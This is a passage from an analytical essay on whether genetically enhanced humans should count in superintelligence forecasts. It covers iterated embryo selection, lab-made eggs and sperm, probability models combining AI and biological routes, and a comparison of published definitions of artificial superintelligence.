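$$7.3 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^m}{0.1}$$

which is about 48 points after ten rounds and can never exceed 73. The 10% is an invented figure. A laboratory could slow the loss by starting with more donors and keeping more embryos each round, but it would have to accept smaller gains per round.

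The score may also become less accurate with each generation. Many of the variants in a score do not affect intelligence themselves but tend to be inherited with variants that do. Each new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and weakens some of those links. Cattle breeders can measure each generation and notice if the gains have stopped, but nobody can test an embryo's intelligence, so the laboratory would discover its mistakes only after the first children had grown up.

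*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that iterated selection would cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price, a laboratory could not run the process separately for every couple, so most parents would have to accept an embryo unrelated to them. They could cross it with their own cells at the end, but that would undo much of the gain.

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They thought it could enable "very large changes" if combined with in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from stem cells. This technique is the missing step in iterated selection.

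### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that later had pups of their own. Only 3.5% of the implanted embryos led to births, according to The Conversation's *First working eggs made from stem cells points to fertility breakthrough*.

Human eggs have proved much harder to make. In September 2025 a team in Oregon announced that it had produced 82 developing eggs from human skin cells and fertilised them, according to AFP's *Human skin cells turned into fertilisable eggs for first time* (2025). The team put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and induced the egg to discard half the chromosomes. Hayashi told Science News that the method was "too inefficient and high risk" for immediate clinical use. Even if it became reliable, it would do little for selection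 among hundreds of embryos, which requires making eggs in bulk, because it uses up a donated egg each time.

Stem cells could provide that, since they multiply in the laboratory. As of September 2025, they had yielded only very primitive human egg cells, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists create human eggs in the lab, using skin cells* (2025). In July 2026 the California company Conception claimed to have gone further, turning blood cells into stem cells and then into thousands of miniature ovaries containing early egg cells (statement reprinted in Langtree, *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*, 2026). Those egg cells had started meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, and each sat inside a follicle, the small structure that supports an egg as it grows.

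Conception has not yet grown these eggs to maturity. It thinks this step "should be quite doable" because it has already done so with donated human tissue, but eggs made entirely from stem cells may behave differently. It also plans animal studies and extensive safety tests before any clinical use. The company has an interest in presenting its progress favorably, and no independent laboratory appears to have confirmed the result.

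Work on making human sperm from stem cells is at a similarly early stage. A University of Pennsylvania team led by Kotaro Sasaki turned human skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into spermatogonia, the cells that give rise to sperm. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) calls this the closest anyone has come to functional human sperm. The researchers combined the human cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. Some of the cells began meiosis but could not mature fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the geneticist George Church's laboratory got human stem cells about two-thirds of the way through meiosis.

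Other groups have made the bolder claim that human sperm can already be made in the laboratory. Delange (2026) discusses such claims in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* and, as the title makes clear, considers it too early to sell the technique.

Infertile couples need one healthy egg or sperm, but iterated selection needs large numbers of both in every round. Damage could also build up over the rounds. If each round had a 5% chance of introducing a serious undetected fault, about 40% of embryos would carry at least one after ten rounds. Success in fertility treatment would therefore be strong evidence that selection among hundreds of embryos was close, but weaker evidence that iterated selection was.

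### Editing embryos instead of choosing them

Germline editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change affects the whole body and can pass to later generations. In the usual proposal, a laboratory injects an embryo with an editing tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. Editing does not require many embryos, and it could add variants that neither parent carries.

Intelligence is hard to raise by gene editing because many variants affect it, each only slightly. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects, the helpful and unhelpful versions are equally common, and together they explain 35% of the variation in IQ. Replacing one unhelpful copy with a helpful one would then raise IQ by about an eighth of a point, so a gain of 15 points would require about 120 edits. Some real variants have larger effects, and starting with those could reduce the number of edits needed.

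Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the differences. A polygenic score can be accurate without this knowledge, because a variant that is only correlated with the real cause still helps to rank embryos, but editing that variant would achieve nothing. Today's scores are therefore less useful for editing than for selection, even apart from the danger of damaging other parts of the genome.

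In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the births of the first gene-edited babies, whose edits targeted a single gene. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* judged that editing could not yet handle more than a few different changes at once. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many changes together "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has a reason to play down editing, but his view fits the technical obstacles. He considers making eggs from stem cells a priority because the number of embryos limits selection.

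A laboratory could in theory avoid editing by building whole chromosomes from scratch, with the preferred version of every variant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the cost of building a full human genome at around $1 billion and described the feat as likely to be decades away.

### Do the effects keep adding up?

Hsu's suggestion that an ideal genome might produce an IQ of around 1,000 comes from simple addition. Assume again that there are $N$ variants of equal effect, with both versions equally common. An average person has half the possible helpful copies. Giving that person the other half would raise their predicted IQ by

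$$\sqrt{2N}$$

genetic standard deviations. With 10,000 variants, that is about 141. If the variants explain 35% of the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 8.9 points, so the total is about 1,250 points.

Even a genius has thousands of genetic variants that lower intelligence, because the chance of inheriting almost none is negligible. By this calculation, replacing those variants could raise intelligence far above that of the smartest people who have ever lived. But the calculation assumes that each variant has the same effect in an ideal genome as in an ordinary one.

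This assumption holds fairly well within the observed range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship between score and ability, with no sign that it levelled off at the extremes. People with scores three standard deviations above average had an advantage of around one to two standard deviations in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. On an IQ scale, that is 15 to 30 points, or about 2% of the distance to Hsu's ideal genome, so the finding is weak evidence that the relationship stays linear over the rest of that distance.

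Breeding of farm animals provides some indirect evidence. Breeders have produced chickens that grow several times as heavy as 1950s chickens did at the same age, so a trait that depends on many genes can move far beyond its original range. These chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Breeders could see which birds were healthy before breeding from them, which iterated embryo selection would not allow. The example suggests that large gains in intelligence are possible, but that maximising one trait can damage others.

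The evidence on side effects in people is mixed. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that, within families, a sibling with a higher genetic score for autism tended to have slightly higher cognitive ability at age 16, by about 1.4 IQ points per standard deviation in the score. Selecting for intelligence might therefore slightly increase the chance of autism.

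The company's study found no such problem with its own score. It checked 20 psychological traits in American children. Those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and no more autistic symptoms than those with lower scores. But this check compared children from different families, so some of the apparent benefits could come from their homes. The children were also only 9 or 10 when researchers first tested them, too young for many psychiatric disorders to have appeared.

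Gusev points out that in UK Biobank, the effects of genetic variants on a person's own cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in the person's parents. If this result is real, a variant that makes someone more intelligent might also make them a worse influence on their own children's intelligence. Gusev thinks hidden errors in the data are a more likely explanation. In that case, the scores may contain errors that nobody understands, and ten rounds of selection would favour those errors as strongly as the real effects.

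The known side effects of a gain of 5 IQ points look small, but nobody has relevant data for a gain of 100. A forecaster should therefore treat the largest projections as calculations about DNA and put a much wider range on what the resulting people would be like.

### Smarter than anyone who has lived

Bostrom thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Producing one such person is much easier. The highest IQ among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 200, though scores that high have no settled meaning. The average member of Bostrom's population would therefore need to score more than 100 points above today's average.

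A group with a smaller average gain could still produce a single record-breaker. Suppose ten rounds of iterated selection raise the average by 48 points, as in the example with a shrinking $\sigma$, and clinics implant enough embryos for 10,000 births. If the influences on IQ that the score misses vary as much as they do in ordinary people, the most capable child would be about 52 points above the group's average, with an IQ of about 200. That is roughly equal to the highest in history. Choosing among ordinary couples' embryos would not be enough, because even choosing from 1,000 embryos raises the average by only about 15 points.

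Neither achievement would necessarily meet Bostrom's definition. Someone slightly more capable than John von Neumann would be the smartest person in history, but she would not "greatly exceed" him. She would also lack the breadth the definition requires, which a group could provide more easily.

Suppose "greatly exceeds" means being as far above the best ordinary person as that person is above the average. The threshold would then be an IQ of about 300 on the same stretched scale. At 7.3 points a round, reaching it would take 28 rounds if no variation were lost. If $\sigma$ shrank by 10% each round, reaching it would be impossible, because the total gain could never exceed 73 points. With the more generous $\sigma$ of 7.5 from the 2014 table and the same shrinkage, the maximum gain would be about 115 points. The resulting IQ of about 215 could surpass everyone who has lived, but it would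 still be well short of 300.

Genetic methods could plausibly produce people smarter than anyone in history, using technologies that do not yet exist. Getting from there to a superintelligence requires genetic effects to stay additive far outside the observed range and genetic variation to last through many rounds of selection.

### From a working technique to a working adult

A forecaster who has estimated when a genetic technique will work also has to add the time it takes to make and raise a person:

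$$\text{date} = \text{year the technique works} + \text{time for selection} + 0.75 + 20$$

The 0.75 is the length of pregnancy in years, and the 20 is a rough allowance for growing up. Research at the highest level usually requires several more years of training, though an enhanced person might need fewer.

This delay sets a lower limit on the date. If a clinic implanted a suitable embryo in January 2027, the child would be born that autumn and turn 20 in 2047. No clinic can produce such an embryo now, so a superintelligent adult who began as an enhanced embryo is very unlikely before 2047. A prodigy who surpassed the world's experts at 14 would bring the limit forward only to 2041. Pearce's proposal for adults to edit their own genes would avoid the wait, but the edits would have to improve a brain that had already developed.

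For iterated selection, suppose safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells become available in 2035 and each round takes six months. Ten rounds would finish in 2040, and the first child would be born around 2041 and turn 20 around 2061. If the eggs and sperm weren't available until 2050, she would turn 20 around 2076. The date could also be later if regulators wanted to see the first children grow up healthy before allowing more, and a group large enough to cover many fields would take longer.

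Metaculus' *By 2050, will genetic engineering techniques be available which can raise IQ* (2022) is about a much smaller gain, 10 IQ points. In November 2025, 242 forecasters gave a 58% chance that such techniques would be available by 2050. By the company's corrected figure, choosing among about 35 embryos would gain that much, so making eggs from stem cells might be enough if the question counts selection as genetic engineering. If a technique first became available in 2050, the first people born using it would turn 20 around 2071.

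Metaculus forecasters expected the hundredth baby selected as an embryo for intelligence to be born by September 2029. That child would turn 20 by 2049. If the parents chose from ten embryos, the child's expected advantage would be the same 4 to 7 points, so the forecast is mostly about how many parents will use embryo selection for intelligence.

Law and public opinion could delay any of these dates. The United States has no federal ban on ranking embryos by predicted intelligence, but Congress has blocked the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start pregnancies with edited embryos. British clinics are mainly limited to testing embryos for serious inherited conditions, and many countries prohibit germline editing. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) presents the policy choice as prohibition or cautious use. *A context-specific evaluation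 of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of polygenic scores for breast cancer, advises against routine use partly because the long-term effects on children's health are unknown.

In surveys cited in *Iterated embryo selection*, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF before 1978, which improved sharply after the first IVF baby was born. Attitudes to enhancement might improve in the same way, although the first IVF baby was visibly healthy at birth, while it would take years to see whether enhancement had worked in a child.

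National bans would do less to prevent the first enhanced child than to limit how many follow. One permissive country and one wealthy sponsor could be enough to produce the first. Several hundred would require many willing parents and clinics, and would be much harder to produce where most people opposed enhancement.

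## How much does counting enhanced humans change the date?

Counting enhanced humans barely changes a forecast if AI is likely to reach superintelligence before they could grow up. If AI development is halted for a long time, counting them can nearly double the probability of superintelligence by a given date. If the definition includes any intellect, superintelligence arrives when the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) or the first biological one does, whichever is earlier, so a forecaster needs a probability for each.

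Let $A$ be the probability that an ASI exists by a given year, and $B$ the probability that an enhanced person or group has reached the threshold by then. Brain emulations run on chips, so they belong in $A$. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both have failed is $(1-A)(1-B)$, and the chance that at least one has succeeded is

$$1-(1-A)(1-B) = A + B(1-A)$$

Counting enhanced humans therefore adds $B(1-A)$, the chance that biology has succeeded and AI has not. Here are three illustrations for the year 2080, all with $B$ at 10%:

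| Illustration | ASI by 2080 ($A$) | Either kind by 2080 | Added by counting enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 95% | 95.5% | 0.5 points |
| Slow AI | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Halted AI | 10% | 19% | 9 points |

The 10% is an assumption. It is roughly the product of a 70% chance that laboratories learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells in time, a 50% chance that someone then uses them for iterated embryo selection, and a 30% chance that the resulting adults reach the threshold by 2080. The 30% is generous if "greatly exceeds" means something like an IQ of 300. With $B$ at 1%, counting enhanced humans would add only 0.9 points even in the Halted AI case.

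A date around 2080 is close to one published estimate. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, expects wide deployment of genetic enhancement to take 15 to 30 years, and the children to need at least another 20 before they contribute much to science. Adding some time for them to solve important problems gives a total of roughly 40 to 50 years, or about 2065 to 2075. This estimate is for enhancement on a huge scale, using artificial wombs and laboratory-made eggs and sperm. A few hundred enhanced people could come sooner, because surrogate mothers could carry them.

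### What happens to the median

The next table extends the three illustrations across the century, again with invented numbers. Each cell gives the probability of ASI, then the probability of either kind of superintelligence.

| By the end of | $B$ | Fast AI | Slow AI | Halted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 30% → 30% | 5% → 5% | 2% → 2% |
| 2040 | 0% | 70% → 70% | 15% → 15% | 4% → 4% |
| 2050 | 0% | 85% → 85% | 25% → 25% | 5% → 5% |
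| 2060 | 2% | 90% → 90.2% | 34% → 35.3% | 6% → 7.9% |
| 2070 | 6% | 93% → 93.4% | 42% → 45.5% | 8% → 13.5% |
| 2080 | 10% | 95% → 95.5% | 50% → 55% | 10% → 19% |
| 2090 | 14% | 96% → 96.6% | 56% → 62.2% | 12% → 24.3% |
| 2100 | 18% | 97% → 97.5% | 60% → 67.2% | 15% → 30.3% |
| **Median** | | 2035 → 2035 | 2080 → 2075 | after 2100 → after 2100 |

Counting enhanced humans leaves the Fast AI median at 2035, because success in biology after that year can't change it. The same is true of any forecast whose median for ASI is before 2047, roughly the earliest likely date for a superintelligent enhanced adult.

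In the Slow AI case, counting enhanced humans moves the median five years earlier. The shift is roughly the probability added near the median divided by how fast the forecast rises there, here 5 percentage points divided by about 1 point a year. In the Halted AI case, neither forecast reaches 50% this century, so the median can't show the effect. Counting enhanced humans still matters most in this case, because it doubles the probability by 2100 from 15% to 30%.

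A method that made adults more intelligent would avoid the 20-year wait, so it could bring the biological date forward to before 2047. But *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that adult methods would probably take decades to develop too. Reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, can draw on evidence from billions of living people about which genetic variants matter, whereas testing a new treatment on one adult might take a year to give a single result. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's. The author works on reprogenetics, so has a reason to favour it, but the argument seems right, since nobody has yet found a method that greatly raises adult intelligence.

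The same essay has a simple model that shows how quickly the room for biology shrinks. Suppose that in each year AGI has a fixed chance $h$ of arriving, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after $t$ years is

$$(1-h)^t$$

The essay uses "AGI" for a system likely to take over the world soon after its creation, so the model also works for ASI. The chance that ASI is still absent after 40 years is about 13% if $h$ is 5%, and about 1.5% if $h$ is 10%. Even if enhanced humans were certain to reach superintelligence in year 40, counting them would add at most that much to the probability of superintelligence by then.

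The essay uses the model to argue for funding enhancement. If enhanced people could prevent an AI catastrophe, bringing their generation forward from year 50 to year 40 would reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points at the lower rate and 1 at the higher. Even a 1-point reduction would be enormously valuable, though most readers of a forecast wouldn't notice a change that small. A forecaster can therefore leave enhanced humans out without implying that research on enhancement is a waste of money.

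### If the routes affect each other

The two routes are probably not independent. A more general formula holds however they are related:

$$P(\text{either}) = A + (1-A) \times P(B \mid \text{no ASI})$$

The effect on the date depends on how likely enhanced humans are to have reached the threshold in futures where AI has not. This probability can be much lower or much higher than $B$.

Counting enhanced humans would add less if biological enhancement succeeded mainly with the help of advanced AI. Suppose $B$ is 10%, but 8 of those 10 points come from futures where an ASI already exists and has sped up the genetics. With $A$ at 50%, counting enhanced humans would add 2 points instead of 5.

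Beren gives another reason to expect this pattern. Decades of work on biological enhancement would also advance neuroscience. If neuroscientists learned to read and edit brains in fine detail, engineers could emulate a brain, and if they worked out the brain's algorithms, engineers could run them on chips. Beren concludes that biological enhancement would produce superintelligence without artificial general intelligence arriving earlier or at about the same time in only a "surprisingly narrow range of scenarios". The argument is strong for methods that require an understanding of the brain, but weaker for embryo selection, which relies on statistical links between genes and test results and could work without that understanding.

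A halt to AI development has the opposite effect. It lowers $A$, which leaves more room for biology, and it may also direct money and talent towards enhancement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a halt that lasts until 2080. Without it, $A$ is 95% and $B$ is 10%. With it, $A$ is 10% and $B$ rises to 20% because of the extra investment. If the routes are independent within each case, the forecasts for 2080 are:

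| | ASI | Either kind |
|---|---|---|
| No halt (80% likely) | 95% | 95.5% |
| Halt (20% likely) | 10% | 28% |
| Overall | 78% | 82% |

Counting enhanced humans adds 4 points overall, and 3.6 of them come from the possibility of a halt. If the forecaster had treated $A$ and $B$ as independent and used their overall averages (78% for $A$ and 12% for $B$), the increase would have been only 2.6 points. So the probability of a long halt can matter more to this calculation than fine details of genetics.

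Such a halt, if agreed today, would have to last at least 35 years on Beren's figures before the first large generation of enhanced adults was ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep current, safe uses of AI. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. But a halt is only one of the four scenarios in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). In the others, the United States races to build superintelligence, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, or countries sabotage each other's AI projects. Sabotage might also delay superintelligence, but it would not include a plan to fund enhancement.

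### Proposals to enhance humans before building ASI

Some people who want a halt hope to use the time to make humans smarter. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the leading answer to the danger is for the world to prevent powerful AGI until people have developed "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of their current vulnerability. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing that update, quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as doubting that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would solve AI alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) without human enhancement.

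Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from theories that merely sounded good. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves, and they would start with ordinary human motives, whereas an AI asked to solve alignment might have motives nobody understood.

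Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the halt must come first. They do not expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, and think a large group of such researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. They suggest that AI designed for biotechnology could speed up the genetic work, but they are very uncertain whether the plan would succeed.

Beren thinks the plan replaces one alignment problem with a harder one. People are known to be selfish, to scheme and to be corrupted by power. Engineers can copy an AI, pause it, restore it to an earlier state and inspect some of its internal reasoning, but they can't do this to a person. An experiment on how genes affect character would take 20 years. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this type of worry by arguing that modestly enhanced people would have almost the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would choose visibly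 altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution, though they accept that the group might try to seize power.

Part of this disagreement is about scale. Beren calculates that if each enhanced person cost $100,000, spending $1 trillion would create 10 million of them a year, and society would soon depend on their decisions. The objections are convincing for a population that large but weaker for a small team, which the rest of society could supervise and outvote. Even so, a team trusted to design an ASI would have unusual power.

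This plan could succeed without producing a biological superintelligence, because someone one or two steps beyond von Neumann would probably still fall short of Bostrom's definition. If a team of such people built an aligned ASI in 2085, superintelligence would arrive that year whether or not the definition counted enhanced humans, even though enhancement would have determined the date.

### Would enhanced people bring ASI sooner?

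Bostrom argued in The Conversation that smarter people would bring machine superintelligence sooner. If he was right, enhancement would also raise $A$. In the Slow AI case, suppose enhanced researchers raise the probability of ASI by 2080 from 50% to 55%. With $B$ still at 10%, the chance of either kind becomes 59.5%. Enhancement then adds 9.5 points to the original 50%, and 5 of those points belong even in a forecast that excludes enhanced humans, because they come from the AI that enhanced researchers might help build.

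These researchers would not need to be superintelligent, so they could affect $A$ before $B$ rises much above zero, but they would have to grow up first. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes a way enhancement could affect AI sooner. If one government pursued enhancement and did not share it, its rivals might rush to build AGI before the enhanced generation came of age, and that rush could bring ASI forward.

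The essay also explains why enhancement might weaken a halt. It distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven methods in huge data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Blue research is harder to ban because a theorist may need only an ordinary computer, which is harder for inspectors to find than a data centre. Enhancement would tend to speed up Blue research because it would help most where progress depends on difficult ideas. Regulation depends more on persuasion and negotiation, which take time however clever the participants are. A halt that created a generation of brilliant theorists could therefore become harder to enforce once they grew up.

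Enhanced humans could also have the opposite effect. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger more clearly, and other people would find it hard to dismiss warnings from many obviously more capable people. The reprogenetics *FAQ* concedes that the effect on motives is probably not very large, because many people in AI want money, power or status and would find another justification. That seems right. Bostrom's prediction is more likely to hold where AI research is legal and well paid, because the field already attracts many talented people. If AI research were halted, it is much less clear that the prediction would hold, since enhanced people might strengthen the ban as well as evade it.

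Enhanced people could also delay the date of ASI, without slowing AI development, by joining the comparison group. If one enhanced person raises the test score that an AI needs from 150 to 240, an AI that improves by 10 points a year reaches it nine years later. Under an any-intellect definition that compares candidates with ordinary people, the same person could qualify as a superintelligence. She could therefore bring forward the date of superintelligence under that definition while delaying the date of ASI, which would make the choice of definition look more important than it is.

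### Which kind will come first?

Forecasting when the first superintelligence will exist requires a different calculation from forecasting which kind will come first. Counting enhanced humans raises the probability of superintelligence by 2100 only through futures in which they reach the threshold by then and no ASI exists. If an enhanced group reached the threshold in 2065 and an ASI followed in 2090, biology would have come first, but counting the group would add nothing to the probability for 2100, because the ASI alone would meet that deadline.

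To find the chance that biology comes first, one has to multiply the biological probability gained in each period by the chance that ASI has not yet arrived, then add the results. Treating the routes as independent and assuming steady changes within each decade of the earlier table gives these results for 2100:

| | ASI first | Biology first | Neither by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 96.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
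| Slow AI | 57.6% | 9.6% | 32.8% |
| Halted AI | 14.0% | 16.3% | 69.7% |

In the Slow AI case, enhanced humans come first in 9.6% of futures, but counting them adds only 7.2 points to the forecast for 2100, because in the other 2.4% an ASI also arrives before the end of the century. Under a long halt, enhanced humans become slightly more likely than an ASI to come first, although neither is likely to arrive by 2100.

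Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that, if nobody restrains AI, it will reach superintelligence before enhanced humans do. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built to compete with early cars. It might be possible in principle to build a horse as fast as a racing car, but the racing car would come first, even if work on the horse had started up to twenty years before the first mass-market car. The analogy shows the advantage of a technology that engineers can improve quickly. It does not apply if governments ban the development of superintelligent AI, which is when Yudkowsky and Soares most want human enhancement to happen.

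### When the choice matters

A forecaster can ignore enhanced humans for any year before about 2047, unless a method of enhancing adults appears. After that, the effect of counting them depends on the threshold and the state of AI. If enhanced humans have a 10% chance of reaching the threshold in futures without ASI, counting them adds at least 5 percentage points to the probability of superintelligence only while the probability of ASI is 50% or lower. If their chance is below 5%, counting them adds less than 5 points however long AI takes.

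Whether enhanced humans count is the main influence on the date only when AI stalls or governments halt it for around half a century, and the threshold for superintelligence is low enough for enhanced people to reach. In the Halted AI case, biology accounts for half of the 30% probability of superintelligence by 2100. A forecast like that should give the probability of ASI and the probability of biological success without ASI separately, so that a reader who doubts the halt or the genetics can replace one number and keep the other.

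## What do current definitions of artificial superintelligence require?

Almost all current definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI) cover only AI, so enhanced humans can't qualify. The definitions differ mainly in whether an AI has to outperform individual people or large groups of them. Suppose an AI system called Solo clearly outperforms the best individual at every cognitive task but does worse than a large organisation on big projects, such as designing an airliner. Only some published definitions would count Solo as a superintelligence.

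Many definitions leave this choice unstated by referring only to "humans". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that when a definition of AGI leaves "human" unspecified, anyone who wants to claim success can quietly choose a comparison group that is easy to beat. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and that no standard specifies which resources a comparison should be based on. Definitions of superintelligence have the same weakness. An AI might beat a lawyer who works from memory but lose to the same lawyer with a law library and a week to prepare.

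### Better than any individual

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans. AlphaFold is already superhuman at its single task, but an ASI would have to be superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

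This definition sets no minimum margin, so an AI slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify. The percentile scale can't represent a larger lead because it stops at 100. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also do things no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but they don't require it.

They also propose no benchmark. They expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, though they think it would be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. This choice could matter a lot for ASI, since people who can use last year's best AI are much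 harder to beat than people who can't.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, defines superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition appears in an introductory paragraph about the goals of AI companies. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until, among other conditions, scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

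"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The first reading is more natural, just as a runner who beats all her classmates is faster than each of them. The ambiguity does little harm in a campaign, because people can agree to stop well short of a threshold without agreeing exactly where it is. It would matter much more to an official deciding whether a particular system was illegal.

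Scher and colleagues similarly define ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" when they describe Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Read literally, "all" is stricter than "essentially all", because it would exclude a system that was still worse than people at writing jokes. But such a system could be just as dangerous, so the book's warning does not depend on the literal reading.

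The AI Futures Project also compares ASI with individual humans, specifically the best ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a lower threshold that Kokotajlo and his co-authors used in 2025, under which AI can automate almost all remote cognitive work at expert level in each field. Because this threshold is lower, a forecast of when AI will reach it is not a forecast for ASI.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is unusually clear about what his "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, may use. It has every interface available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access, and it can give instructions to people. Solo would easily meet this description if it had the same access.

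*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines ASI as AI that surpasses people in virtually all domains and "can potentially set its own goals". The second condition is separate from performance, so a system that outperformed everyone but could only answer questions might not qualify. This condition is hard to apply, though, because "potentially" could cover any system that its owner might one day allow to act independently.

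### Better than any group

Other definitions require an ASI to surpass people working together. OpenAI has described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together, according to Fortune (2024). That clearly excludes Solo, but there is no accepted way to add up the intelligence of eight billion people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can" perform. It describes the bare minimum as many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed, and coordinate extremely well.

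Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the human comparison group in much more detail. Their ASI must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less, and meet both requirements for virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

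Let $A_i(t)$ be the quality of the AI's result on task $i$ after $t$ years, and $H_i(g,t)$ the result of a group $g$ with 2010 technology. If the AI must be ten times faster, the requirement is

$$A_i(1) > \max_g H_i(g,10) \quad \text{for virtually all } i$$

The maximum covers groups of any size from one person to tens of thousands. Genewein and colleagues include single people because adding more sometimes worsens performance. For example, an AI improvising a speech has to beat the best individual speaker rather than a group.

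Thirty thousand experts working for ten years contribute 300,000 person-years, which is like devoting an entire research field or a large corporation to one task. The AI is compared with a new group of this size on each task, so outperforming one company at its own business would fall far short of this standard. However, the AI may itself consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

The definition uses 2010 because human ability depends on technology. People with better computers, textbooks and education can do more, so a standard based on current human ability would keep rising. Genewein and colleagues judge that their hypothetical group could not build its own ASI to keep up, even in ten years. The fixed date also excludes the AI systems that humans are being compared with from the measure of human ability, which solves the problem about tools that Morris and colleagues left open.

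It is less clear whether the group may use what it invents along the way. The wording seems to allow this, and a ban would be strange, since many of the hardest problems can only be solved by inventing something. Allowing inventions makes the standard harder to meet wherever a narrow AI is enough to do the task. For example, researchers who started with the technology of 2010 had built AlphaGo by 2016. If the task were to play Go, a group of tens of thousands could presumably build something similar, and the ASI would have to beat that program as well as the best human player.

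No one can hold this contest, because the experts of 2010 can't unlearn what they have learned since. Genewein and colleagues offer the numbers to make an informal idea more concrete, and acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite benchmark. A judge would have to estimate what the group could have achieved, perhaps from what real research fields have done in a decade.

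Genewein and colleagues also rejected the stricter "human obsolescence" definition, under which a large group of people could add virtually nothing to the AI's performance. They objected to its higher threshold and worried that readers would think people no longer had any role, although someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people want. The higher threshold seems the stronger reason, because a better name would have solved the other problem.

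### A measure that ignores what the agent is made of

Genewein and colleagues base their idea of a scale of intelligence on a formal measure from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The environment gives an agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player should always guess one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player will notice if they are biased and change strategy.

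The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, represented by the way it chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose total reward can't exceed 1.
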